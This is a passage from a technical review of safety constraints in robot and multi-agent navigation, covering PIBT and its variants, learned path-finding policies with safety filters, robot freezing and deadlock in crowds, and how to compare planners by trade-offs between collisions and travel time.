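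A learned terminal cost does not ensure that the robot makes progress. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) therefore adds a second hard constraint, which requires an upper estimate of the remaining cost at the end of the plan to be lower than the learned cost at the start. The estimate accounts for uncertainty in the robot's movements and in the value network.

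Such a rule makes accurate values even more important. With unconstrained values, the rule would exclude standing still at the blocked doorway, because it brings the agent no closer to the goal, and turning back, because every step back appears to increase the remaining distance. No short plan would then be feasible. With constrained values, turning back counts as progress and satisfies the rule.

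Other planners learn a separate value for safety and use it as a constraint on the last predicted state. This value usually comes from Hamilton–Jacobi analysis and is the closest the agent would come to an obstacle if it acted as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means a collision is inevitable. The value can never exceed the current distance to an obstacle, and it is lower if the agent would later get closer.

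*Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses that fact. Its network predicts only how much to subtract from the current distance, and that amount can't be negative, so the result is always at least as cautious as a plain distance check. In the braking example, the agent is 0.825 m from the wall and needs 1.125 m to stop. The correct amount to subtract is 1.125 m, which gives −0.3 m and rules the state out. If the network predicts 0.5 m, the result is 0.325 m and the planner wrongly accepts the state, but a plain distance check would accept it too.

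*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the limits of a learned safety constraint. A state that satisfies the constraint may have no next state that does, so recursive feasibility is not assured. The constraint is also difficult to optimise under, and the optimiser may return a plan that violates it. The designer can compensate for errors in the learned safety value by requiring a higher value. The paper's safety value covers an unlimited future, which makes it stricter than one that covers a limited time. A one-step planner with a list of actions avoids the optimisation difficulty because it only has to evaluate the safety value at each predicted state, but errors in that value still affect it.

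## Several agents choosing at the same moment

Two warehouse robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and both need to cross it. Each robot predicts that the other will stay where it is, so entering the cell passes its safety check. Both enter and collide, although each chose an action from its permitted set.

The forecasts failed because the robots were deciding at the same moment. A more cautious forecast doesn't help much. If each robot allows for the other entering, both have to wait, and neither ever crosses.

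Safety here depends on the joint action, the combination of moves that all agents make in the same step. The two robots have four joint actions, and only the one in which both enter is unsafe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example with the same structure, in which the team does best when one agent acts and the other holds back. If each agent's mask permits only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to hold back, and the team loses its best safe joint action.

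A central planner could avoid this by applying the constrained decision rule to joint actions. But if each agent can move in four directions or wait, 10 agents have about 9.8 million joint actions (5¹⁰), and 20 agents have about 95 trillion.

### How PIBT chooses a joint action

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which Keisuke Okumura and co-authors introduced in 2019, finds a safe joint action without listing every possible one. It is a one-step planner for multi-agent path finding, in which each agent on a grid has a goal cell and at every step either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell.

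*winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) describes two hard constraints: no two agents may end a step in the same cell, and no two may swap cells. Agents in a loop may all move forward by one cell. The leaf value is the distance to the goal, and shorter is better. PIBT measures this distance along the shortest route around the fixed obstacles, ignoring the other agents.

Okumura (2023), in *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, gives the procedure in a few lines of code. In words, it works like this:

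1. Take the agents in order of priority, skipping any that already have a move.
2. List the agent's own cell and the neighbouring cells, starting with the one closest to its goal.
3. Reserve the first cell that would not break either constraint, given the moves already chosen.
4. If an agent without a move stands in that cell, plan for that agent next. It inherits the priority of the agent pushing it.
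5. If the pushed agent finds a cell, both agents keep their choices. If it finds none, it stays where it is, and the agent that pushed it tries the next cell on its own list. This is the backtracking.

### A push that succeeds

Suppose a grid has cells A, B and C in its top row and D, E and F below them. Agent 1 is at A and its goal is C. Agent 2 is at B and its goal is A. Agent 1 has the higher priority.

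B is the best cell for agent 1, so agent 1 reserves it. Agent 2 is standing there and has to plan next.

| Cell | Distance from agent 2's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Excluded, because the agents would swap cells |
| B | 1 | Excluded, because agent 1 has reserved it |
| E | 2 | Free, so agent 2 takes it |
| C | 2 | Not tried |

In the first step, agent 1 moves to B and agent 2 moves to E. Agent 1 reaches C in the second step, and agent 2 can reach A in the third.

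E and C are equally far from agent 2's goal, so PIBT could just as well have tried C first. Agent 1 would then have pushed agent 2 again, from C to F, and agent 2 would have needed at least five steps. The distances don't reflect this because they ignore agent 1. Okumura and colleagues show two agents taking a similar detour as they change places, and attribute it to planning only one step ahead. Their extension, winPIBT, plans several steps for each agent.

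### A push that fails

Suppose three agents fill a corridor of three cells. Agent 1 has the highest priority. It is at the left end, and its goal is the right end.

Agent 1 reserves the middle cell. Agent 2, in the middle, can't stay there or swap with agent 1, so it reserves the right-hand cell. Agent 3 can't stay in the right-hand cell or move to the middle one, which agent 1 has reserved. Agent 3's search fails, which makes agent 2's search fail too. Agent 1 goes back to its list and reserves its own cell, so all the agents wait.

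No planner could do better in a full corridor, but PIBT can also get stuck when there is a way out. Suppose only two agents stand in the corridor, one at each end, and want to swap places. A side bay opens off the middle cell, so one agent could pull into it and let the other pass. Under PIBT, the higher-priority agent moves to the middle and tries to push the other out of the end cell, but the other has nowhere to go. The higher-priority agent then waits in the middle, one step from its goal, rather than enter the bay, which is two steps from its goal. If the priorities keep their order, both agents wait forever.

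### What PIBT guarantees

PIBT always finds a collision-free joint action, because no agents collide if they all wait. It is therefore recursively feasible on any map, as long as the agents can stop immediately.

Progress is guaranteed only on maps where any two neighbouring cells lie on a loop of at least three cells. The 2×3 grid meets this condition, but the corridor doesn't, with or without the bay. On such a map, the highest-priority agent always gets the neighbouring cell it wants, because the agents ahead of it can each push the next one along the loop until one of them moves into a free cell or the cell that the highest-priority agent is leaving.

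An agent's priority rises at every step until it reaches its goal, then drops. Every agent therefore eventually has the highest priority and can reach its goal, as *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains. According to Okumura and colleagues, this takes at most the number of agents multiplied by the greatest distance between any two cells, which is 2 × 3 = 6 steps for two agents on the 2×3 grid.

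The guarantee does not ensure that all agents are at their goals at the same time, because an agent that has reached its goal can later be pushed off it. This matters little in a warehouse where robots keep receiving new tasks. If all agents must end at their goals, PIBT is incomplete, meaning it can fail on problems that have a solution.

LaCAM, a search method by Okumura, removes this weakness by using PIBT to propose the next positions and trying other combinations when a proposal doesn't lead to a solution. An improved version solved 99% of 13,900 benchmark problems, with up to 1,000 agents, within ten seconds. But LaCAM searches whole journeys and needs a central planner.

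### Why a better joint step barely helps

PIBT takes the first safe joint action it finds, which can be a very poor one. The leading agent moves forward even if that forces several others back, when the group would lose less progress if the leading agent backed up instead.

*Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (Gandotra, Veerapaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from PIBT's joint action and uses the remaining planning time to search for the one with the lowest total distance to the goals. The method keeps the search manageable by planning separately for groups of agents that don't affect one another. In one run with 500 agents, it found the best joint action at every step in less than a second.

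However, whole journeys improved by less than about 2%, and the new method solved fewer problems than PIBT on two of the four maps. When a low-priority agent blocks a corridor, the best joint action for a single step can be for both agents to wait. Waiting is again best at the next step, so they stay stuck. PIBT's push is worse at first but clears the way. Gandotra and colleagues largely restored the success rate with a version that searches only among moves that are equally good for the agent making them.

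The gain is probably small because the leaf value assumes that each agent will have a clear route after this step, and a more thorough search for the best joint action doesn't correct that assumption.

### Robots that have to turn

Many warehouse robots have to turn before they can drive in a new direction. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that, for these robots, a successful push no longer means the cell will be empty at the next step.

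In *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*, Yukhnevich and Andreychuk (2025) let each agent choose a sequence of three to five actions. With three actions, a pushing agent can spend two steps turning or waiting and enter the cell on the third, so the agent in its way has two steps to turn before it leaves. On maps that meet the loop condition, the agent with the highest priority gets closer to its goal within three steps.

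Each agent carries out the first action of its sequence and then plans again. If it finds no new sequence, it continues with the old one and adds a wait at the end. The old sequences are free of collisions with one another, so they serve the same purpose as a backup manoeuvre.

Yukhnevich and Andreychuk tested the method on five maps from a competition, sponsored by Amazon Robotics, that allowed one second of planning per step. Even with 10,000 agents, the basic method took less than 100 ms. They also combined it with a search for improvements and with penalties for crowded areas. On three of the maps, this version reached at least as many goals per step as any competing method, including the winners of two past competitions. Three-action sequences usually worked best. Longer sequences more often conflict with several agents at once, and the method skips any that do.

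### PIBT as a filter for learned policies

A learned path-finding policy is usually a neural network that gives each agent a probability for each of its five moves. The agents choose separately, so their moves can conflict. A simple safety filter makes every agent in a conflict wait. A waiting agent can block others, so the filter repeats the check until no conflicts remain. This prevents collisions, but if the agents propose the same moves at the next step, the filter stops them again.

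In *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead pass each agent's full ranking of moves to PIBT. When two agents want the same empty cell, the higher-priority agent enters it and the other tries its second choice.

They tested both filters on a 32×32 grid with obstacles in 10% of the cells, using 25 sets of starting points and goals with five random seeds each. The two networks were MAGAT, an established policy whose agents exchange messages, and a much smaller network without messages, trained on the same map. The table shows how often all agents reached their goals. A dash means no result was reported.

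| Agents | MAGAT, conflicting agents wait | MAGAT with PIBT | Small network, conflicting agents wait | Small network with PIBT | PIBT with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | – | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | – | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | – | 0% | – | 0% | 55% |

Both filters prevent every collision, so they differ only in how much progress the agents make. The PIBT filter also added very little computation, with a fast implementation taking 0.05 ms per step for 200 agents.

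The last column shows that PIBT did better without a network in crowded settings. One reason to use a network anyway is that it can shorten routes. With 50 agents, MAGAT's routes averaged 23.5 steps, compared with 25.9 for PIBT alone, but with 200 agents MAGAT's routes were longer. Veerapaneni and colleagues got the best routes by ranking moves by distance and using MAGAT only to break ties. These routes were around 10% shorter than LaCAM's.

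Networks also help when the distances are unreliable. When the researchers reduced each distance by a random amount of up to 10%, PIBT failed completely. Thirty cells from the goal, the error can reach three steps. Neighbouring cells differ by only one step, so the errors can easily make the farther cell appear closer.

The filter worked worse when it always tried the most probable move first than when it drew the order at random according to the probabilities. With the fixed order, pairs of agents often moved back and forth between the same few positions.

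### Learned planners in 2026

The PIBT filter still makes a large difference to newer networks. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) compared success rates with and without the filter on 2,800 problems from six kinds of map.

| Network | With PIBT | Without PIBT |
|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 80.1% | 37.4% |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 80.2% | 55.0% |
| MAGAT, retrained | 78.4% | 62.4% |
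| ReCAT, largest version | 94.9% | 85.6% |

ReCAT, Suzuki and Okumura's own design, gained the least from the filter, probably because its proposals left fewer conflicts to resolve. Part of its training used PIBT, so they had to decide what to record when the filter changed an agent's choice. They recorded every move that PIBT had tried for the agent, including the rejected ones. Compared with recording only the final move, this reduced travel costs in all eight comparisons, but its effect on success rates was mixed.

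ReCAT also ran with 100,000 agents on a 512×512 grid, and 99.7% of them were at their goals at the end. The network took 1.2 s per step, and the network and filter together took 8.2 s. The filter was written in Python, a slow language for this kind of work.

He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PRIMAL3* that a PIBT filter mainly keeps the next step safe and does not ensure progress over time. If the filter assigns new priorities at every step, the same agent can lose out repeatedly. Their filter therefore tracks how long each agent has waited and combines this with the agent's distance to its goal and a learned priority.

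Remembered priorities restore only part of PIBT's original guarantee. That guarantee also relies on the leading agent choosing the cell closest to its goal, but a network may rank another cell higher. The filter still prevents collisions, but the proof that every agent reaches its goal no longer applies.

### Splitting the safe set in advance

PIBT needs a central computer or an exchange of messages at every step. Designers can avoid both by giving each agent its own permitted set in advance, chosen so that every combination of permitted actions is safe. If Uᵢ is the set for agent i, the condition is

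U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ ⊆ the set of safe joint actions.

At the empty cell, for example, one robot may enter or wait while the other must wait. This split keeps two of the three safe joint actions. With four robots around the cell, five joint actions are safe: everybody waits, or exactly one robot enters. A split still keeps only two of them. Three robots have to wait even if the fourth has no wish to enter. (ORCA's half-planes are a split of this kind for velocities.)

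If all agents know the full state and at least one joint action is safe, a split always exists, because each agent's set can contain just its part of that action. A split may not exist when agents see only part of the state. For example, if an agent has to wait in one situation and move in another but can't tell the two apart, it has no action that is safe in both.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured this effect on very small grids. Each agent's filter tracks the situations still possible given what the agent has seen, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. A cautious version uses one general rule, while a permissive version distinguishes situations by what the agents can observe. The agents picked at random from their permitted actions. The table shows the results on 4×4 grids with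 nine obstacles.

| Agents | Range of sight (cells) | Collisions without a filter | All goals reached, cautious | All goals reached, permissive | No permitted action, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72.7% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 72.7% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 72.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 96.9% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 96.9% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

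Neither filter allowed any collisions. The cautious filter prevented them mostly by keeping agents in place. The permissive filter worked well for two agents that could see at least one cell around them, but with three agents and the same range of sight, it ran out of permitted actions in 41.4% of runs.

These figures may also be too favourable, because Yang and Yoshida banned agents from sharing a cell but not from swapping cells. Nine obstacles leave only seven free cells, so two agents that meet head-on often have no way around each other, but in this test they could swap places.

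### Promises between agents

Adalat and colleagues recover some of the lost joint actions by having agents make promises to one another. In one of their tests, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always have a way back. If its mask has to account for the others stepping off their plates, the runner can never enter a doorway. If they promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the mask can allow it to enter.

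A set of such promises, one per agent, is called a contract. Before training, a program checks that the promises together imply the safety requirement and that every agent will always have an action that keeps its promise. Each agent can rely on the others' promises because the program checks the whole set at once. Adalat and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, in which an agent can rely only on agents that come before it in a fixed order.

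In three of their six test environments, ordinary masks that had to be safe against every teammate action could not enforce the chosen safety requirement. One of the three was a warehouse where an empty robot could block a loaded one. The two robots had to make compatible moves in the same step, and none of the blocking robot's moves was safe against every move the loaded robot could make.

The program certified only 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts for a line of cars and 390 of 4,097 for a food-gathering task. During training, the agents tried different certified contracts and came to favour those that earned the team more. Contracts earned higher rewards than ordinary masks where such masks were possible, and the results approached those of a central controller with a shield.

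The tests involved only two or three controlled agents, with three training runs per setting. Several safety requirements were rules of conduct, such as keeping a reserved route clear, so the results provide little evidence about collisions in a crowd. The method also requires a finite model of the environment, and the number of possible contracts grows quickly with the number of agents.

### Priorities, fixed splits or full communication

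Full communication lets agents consider every safe joint action, but the computation grows quickly. PIBT needs less communication, because only agents that get in each other's way have to coordinate. It also adapts to whichever agents are nearby, whereas a contract has to be worked out for a particular group and task.

Fixed splits cope better with an agent that doesn't move as planned. In the 2×3 grid, PIBT sends agent 1 into B because agent 2 is about to leave. If agent 2's wheels slip, agent 1 hits agent 2. With a fixed split in which every agent is always allowed to wait, an unexpected stop causes no collision, because the split already allows for it. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) adapts PIBT to such delays.

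Under that protection, no agent may enter a cell until the agent in it has left, so a line of robots can't move forward together, and a loop with a robot in every cell can't move at all. Designers therefore have some reason to prefer priorities where robots are reliable and space is tight, and fixed splits where messages or motors often fail.

All three approaches require the agents to follow the same rules. A pedestrian in the warehouse won't give way to a robot just because the robot has a higher priority, so the robots have to treat the pedestrian as a moving obstacle and rely on a forecast of their movement.

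## What the constraint costs in time and progress

A hard constraint can slow an agent down in four ways. The agent may have to take a longer route. It may freeze, stopping or circling because no action that makes progress passes the safety check. Two cautious agents may deadlock, each waiting for the other to move. People or machines may exploit the agent once they learn that it always gives way.

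### Longer routes

In open space, a wide margin makes the route only slightly longer. If the agent walks 10 m to its goal and a person stands halfway along the straight line, passing with a clearance of 0.3 m adds about 0.16 m to the route, and a clearance of 1 m adds about 0.5 m.

The delay increases abruptly when the required margin becomes too large for the agent to fit through a gap. For example, if a gap between two people leaves 0.2 m on each side of the agent, it goes through with a required margin of 0.15 m but has to walk around both people with a margin of 0.25 m.

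A constraint can also save time overall. In the connected-vehicle simulations by Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, more vehicles got through with the filters that prevented every collision than with no filter.

### Why better forecasts don't stop freezing

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough.

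Suppose three people walk side by side towards the agent down a corridor 6 m wide, with their centres 1, 3 and 5 m from one wall. The agent and the people each have a radius of 0.3 m. The planner forecasts each person separately, and the region each person might occupy grows by 0.4 m per second in every direction. After one second, the agent's centre must stay at least 1 m from each forecast position, and the three exclusion zones together span the corridor. An agent that would meet the people after 1.5 s therefore finds no way through, even though there is 1.4 m of free space between each pair of neighbours.

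With a more precise forecaster, the regions might grow by only 0.1 m per second, and the agent would still have a usable gap between the zones after 1.5 s. Some planners go further and hold the uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, because the robot will soon measure everyone's position again.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more precise forecasts alone can't solve the problem. Suppose the three people now walk in the middle of a narrower corridor, with no room to pass along the walls. Their centres are 1.1 m apart, which leaves 0.5 m between their bodies, and the agent is 0.6 m wide. Even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the agent contains no gap wide enough for it. But if two neighbours each move 10 cm aside, the agent fits. People often make room for one another this way, but a forecast that treats each person independently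 leaves this out. In a dense enough crowd, a planner that uses such forecasts will therefore freeze, however accurate they are.

Trautman's remedy is to forecast the paths of the robot and the people together, giving more weight to combinations in which they make room for one another. The robot takes its next move from this forecast. He tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. At close to one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version, and one based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

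These results also show that excessive caution can be dangerous. In one cafeteria run, a robot that expected no cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

### Relying on people to make room

The objection to this remedy is that it makes safety depend on others yielding. A joint forecast can fail when someone looking at a phone doesn't yield, just as ORCA failed in the SARL experiment when people stopped avoiding the robot.

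A one-step planner can reduce this risk by using different forecasts for the score and the safety check. It can calculate the leaf value using a forecast that people will make room, which gives the agent a reason to approach a narrow gap. For the permitted set, it can use a forecast that they will keep walking straight, so the agent approaches only at speeds that let it stop or back away in time. The agent goes through once the gap has opened. This takes some extra time and may not work if nobody notices the agent, but wrongly predicting that people will make room doesn't cause a collision.

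*SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead puts people's reactions into the constraints. Its planner optimises a short sequence of robot movements. For each sequence it considers, it predicts how every person would respond at each step if they followed ORCA, and it requires the robot to keep a minimum distance from the predicted positions. Each ORCA response is itself the solution to an optimisation problem, so the planner has to solve one optimisation problem with others inside it. *SICNav* replaces the inner problems with the equations their solutions must satisfy, so a standard solver can handle everything at once.

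In simulation, the planner looked 1 s ahead in steps of 0.25 s. The table shows results with three simulated people, who followed either ORCA or the social force model.

| Planner | Success, ORCA people | Time, ORCA people (s) | Success, social-force people | Time, social-force people (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICNav, told people's goals | 100% | 4.24 | 100% | 4.84 |
| SICNav, goals estimated | 100% | 4.37 | 100% | 4.81 |
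| Same optimiser, constant-velocity forecast | 98% | 7.06 | 99% | 6.25 |
| SARL | 73% | 27.21 | 64% | 34.82 |
| Dynamic window approach | 57% | 52.09 | 96% | 16.66 |

The third row is the most useful comparison, because that planner had the same cost function and constraints as SICNav and differed only in its forecast. In one scene, simulated people blocked a doorway. SICNav's robot moved towards them and they stepped aside, while the robot with the constant-velocity forecast moved back and forth in front of the door.

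The ORCA tests favour SICNav because the simulated people follow the same rule that SICNav uses to predict them. The social-force tests are fairer, and SICNav kept its advantage in time in those tests. However, it had collision rates of 2% to 3% when they included five simulated people.

Samavi and colleagues also ran a real robot 80 times in a laboratory with one to three people. With three people, the robot strayed an average of 0.17 m from the straight path and spent 0.36 s per run too close to someone, compared with 0.27 m and 0.77 s for the constant-velocity version. With one or two people, the robot spent slightly longer too close to someone than the constant-velocity version did.

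In another test, two people walked straight at the robot. Its planner predicted that they would walk around it, but the robot replanned ten times a second and kept backing away until they stopped. This worked because there was space behind the robot. The constraints include slack variables, so they are not strictly hard.

### Deadlock in doorways and corridors

A single robot can freeze among people who keep moving, but deadlock needs at least two agents that keep each other from making progress, like the two cautious warehouse robots that both wait beside an empty cell. Their permitted sets are never empty, because waiting is always permitted.

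*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on navigation through doorways, corridors and similar places. It defines a social mini-game as a situation in which all the preferred paths of at least two agents conflict for some time, so at least one agent has to change plans. Most involve two to four agents. The paper traces many of the deadlocks to symmetry, because agents with the same information, abilities and incentives tend to make the same choice.

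Designers can break the symmetry in several ways:

- A traffic rule, such as always keeping to the right, settles who goes where, but it can make routes longer and ignores who is in a hurry.
- An auction lets agents bid for the right to go first, which can delay the others.
- A priority order, like the one in PIBT, decides which agent must move out of the way.
- A local joint plan can take over when ordinary avoidance fails. In ORCA-MAPF, robots whose average speed drops too low share their positions, treat the area as a small grid and solve it together. Chandra and colleagues report that this raised success from 15% to 99% in some tests.

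They recommend preventing deadlocks rather than resolving them afterwards, because prevention usually disturbs the agents' movements less. Two people who meet at a doorway can often get through with a small change of speed, without either having to stop or step aside.

Chandra and colleagues measure delay by comparing each agent's travel time among other agents with its travel time alone, using the same planner. If two robots each need 6 s alone but take 7 s and 9 s together, the average delay is 2 s. The researchers also measure how much each agent makes the others change their movements. This matters because a robot can reduce its own delay by delaying the others.

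### Yielding as a social dilemma

*L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) treats the robot and the crowd as players in a game in which each side can give way or push ahead. The delays in this example are invented.

| | Others give way | Others push ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Robot gives way | Robot 1 s, others 1 s | Robot 3 s, others 0 s |
| Robot pushes ahead | Robot 0 s, others 3 s | Robot 5 s, others 5 s |

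Both sides do reasonably well if both give way. But a hard constraint can make it predictable that the robot will always give way. If the others know this, they save a second by pushing ahead, and the robot loses three seconds at every meeting.

If the robot pushed ahead with probability q, the others would lose an average of 5q seconds by pushing and 1 + 2q seconds by giving way. Pushing would no longer save them time once q reached one third. A robot that must avoid every collision can't threaten to push ahead by driving at people, so it needs another way to assert itself.

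Nishimura and Yonetani gave their robot a beep that makes people within 1 m in front of it move away. The robot plans one step ahead with 17 actions: eight directions with or without a beep, and standing still. Its reward includes penalties for beeping near people and for coming too close to them. They compared their method with SARL, which could only steer or wait, on 500 test cases for each crowd size.

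| People | Collisions, L2B | Collisions, SARL | Timeouts, L2B | Timeouts, SARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 11.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 18.4% | 0% | 11.6% |

The beep almost eliminated timeouts, but with 10 or 15 people the collision rate nearly doubled. The robot learned to beep more often as the crowd grew to 15 people and less often with 20, probably because people in a packed crowd had nowhere to go. Neither planner used a hard constraint. The simulated people responded to every beep within range, however many they had heard, so the tests don't show whether real people would start to ignore the beeps.

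### Can a filtered robot compete?

*Turning Safety into Competence* tests whether a safety filter has to make a robot vulnerable to an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Two simulated four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot moving faster towards the other counts as the cause. In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

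The researchers trained one set of robots with a filter that allows for the opponent's worst move. Four other sets learned safety through their training objectives. One method ended the episode at a violation, another subtracted a penalty, and the other two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, limited expected violations. These four sets also played with the filter added after training. The table gives each method's win rate against all the others.

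| Training method | Symmetric game | Symmetric, filter added later | Attack and defence | Attack and defence, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Filter on throughout | 76.5% | – | 77.5% | – |

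In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter after training reduced the win rates of three of the four methods, because the robots kept proposing moves that the filter had to override. The robots that had trained with the filter won most often in both games. They were also harder to exploit. In the symmetric game, their strongest opponent's win rate against them was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods.

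This is good evidence that a filter doesn't have to make a robot weak, at least under rules that punish the aggressor. An opponent that drove into the filtered robot would lose the game, but a pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot usually faces no penalty. Nobody trained an opponent to beat the filtered robots, so the 11 points may understate how exploitable they are. The learned filter was also imperfect, unlike the one in the accompanying proof, and the filtered robots still broke a safety rule in 10% of the symmetric games.

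In trials against a person, the filtered robot scored in seven of ten attacks and stopped the attacker in seven of ten defences. The next-best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, a difference too small to mean much after ten trials. The CPO robot committed no safety violations while defending, but it never stopped the attacker because it hardly challenged them.

### How to read a trade-off curve

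A designer can usually shorten travel times by accepting more collisions, so it is hard to judge a planner from a single collision rate and average travel time. A trade-off curve is more informative. To draw one, the designer runs the same planner with several safety margins or risk limits and plots the collision rate against the average travel time for each setting.

| Planner | Required clearance (m) | Collisions | Average time (s) |
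|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4% | 10 |
| A | 0.3 | 2% | 12 |
| A | 0.5 | 1% | 16 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5% | 15 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.5% | 12 |

Switching from A to B gains nothing that adjusting A's margin would not. B has fewer collisions than the first row and takes five seconds longer, but A can do better by varying its clearance. If A used 0.3 m on half of its journeys and 0.5 m on the other half, it would collide on 1.5% of them and take 14 s on average. C offers a better trade-off than A, because it matches the time of A's middle setting with fewer collisions.

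Two planners' curves of risk against speed can cross, so one may be better at low risk and the other at high speed. The comparison is fair only if both planners face the same crowds and the designer has tuned both with equal care.

### A left turn across traffic

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained learners at a simulated junction without traffic lights. A car had to turn left while avoiding a pedestrian, another car or both. It could brake hard or moderately, keep its speed, or accelerate.

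Before training, the researchers divided positions and speeds into a grid and calculated, for each action in each state, the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision. They permitted an action only if this probability exceeded 0.9999. A grid covering both a pedestrian and another car would have had about 23 million states, so they solved the two cases separately and permitted only the actions that passed both checks. If no action passed both, the car braked hard.

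The unconstrained learner received a penalty for collisions instead. Two other policies helped interpret the results. One chose at random from the permitted actions, and the other followed handwritten driving rules. Each ran 10,000 times in every setting.

| Policy | Collisions, pedestrian | Steps, pedestrian | Collisions, car | Steps, car | Collisions, both | Steps, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
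| Random permitted action | 0% | 77.1 | 0% | 76.3 | 0% | 87.3 |
| Handwritten rules | 0.05% | 41.8 | 2.18% | 26.6 | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Constrained learner | 0% | 17.2 | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 28.5 |

The mask prevented the collisions by itself, since random choices (first row) were just as safe as trained ones. Training cut the crossing time to about a third or less.

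The constrained learner took about 52% longer than the unconstrained one with another car present and 28% longer with both a car and a pedestrian, but it was 24% faster with only a pedestrian. A mask can't create a faster route, so the unconstrained learner could have driven the same way but evidently hadn't found the better policy. The constrained learner didn't have to discover which actions were dangerous.

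Bouton and colleagues then varied the penalties for a collision and for each action, and plotted collisions against crossing time. The constrained learner reached combinations of safety and speed that the unconstrained one didn't reach at any setting. When they raised the collision penalty to 5, the unconstrained car stayed at its starting point, so a penalty can also freeze an agent.

This is evidence of a better curve, but the constrained learner had more information. Its mask came from a model of how the simulated traffic moved, and it had access to the direction the other car would turn. The curves came from changing the rewards, so they don't show how much time the car would save if it were allowed a risk above one in 10,000.

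### Relaxing social rules in stages

Some of the lost time and progress comes from making too many rules hard. In the pedestrian example, requiring 0.5 m of clearance leaves the agent with no permitted action. A designer can instead layer the requirements, so that the planner relaxes the clearance when no action satisfies it but always enforces the rule against contact. In the example, the planner falls back to 0.3 m, which permits sidestep and stop, and picks sidestep because it scores higher.

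A planner that relaxes a rule only when no action is permitted can still freeze, because standing still often satisfies every rule. It needs another trigger, such as a limit on how long the agent may go without making progress.

All four levels in *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* include a time limit. The second level drops the general minimum distance from people, the third instead drops the distance suited to each person's activity, and the fourth drops both.

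A large language model proposes each action and checks it. If the action fails the check, the model tries again at the next level. At the last level, the robot carries out the action even if it fails, so collision avoidance is not a hard constraint there. A planner that needs a hard constraint should end with a tested backup manoeuvre instead.

With GPT-5 as the language model, the layered method raised the success rate from 60% to 100% among five simulated people and from 40% to 80% among ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relaxing the rules, because the method also gave the model a structured description of the scene and step-by-step instructions. To save computing time, the researchers used only the first level in the demonstrations with real robots, so those runs did not test the staged relaxation.

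### How tests can hide the cost

Chandra and colleagues point out that simulated people usually either follow a reciprocal avoidance rule or replay recorded walks. People who follow the rule always dodge, which makes aggressive robots look safe. Replayed people never react, so they can walk into a robot that has stopped to let them pass. Good results in both kinds of test are more convincing than good results in only one.

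Average times can mislead if they leave out failed runs. In the L2B experiment, SARL averaged 13.50 s among 20 people, slightly faster than L2B's 13.85 s, but these figures cover only successful runs. SARL ran out of time in 11.6% of runs and L2B in none. If each timeout counted as 25 s, SARL's average over all collision-free runs would rise to 15.1 s, and L2B would be faster.

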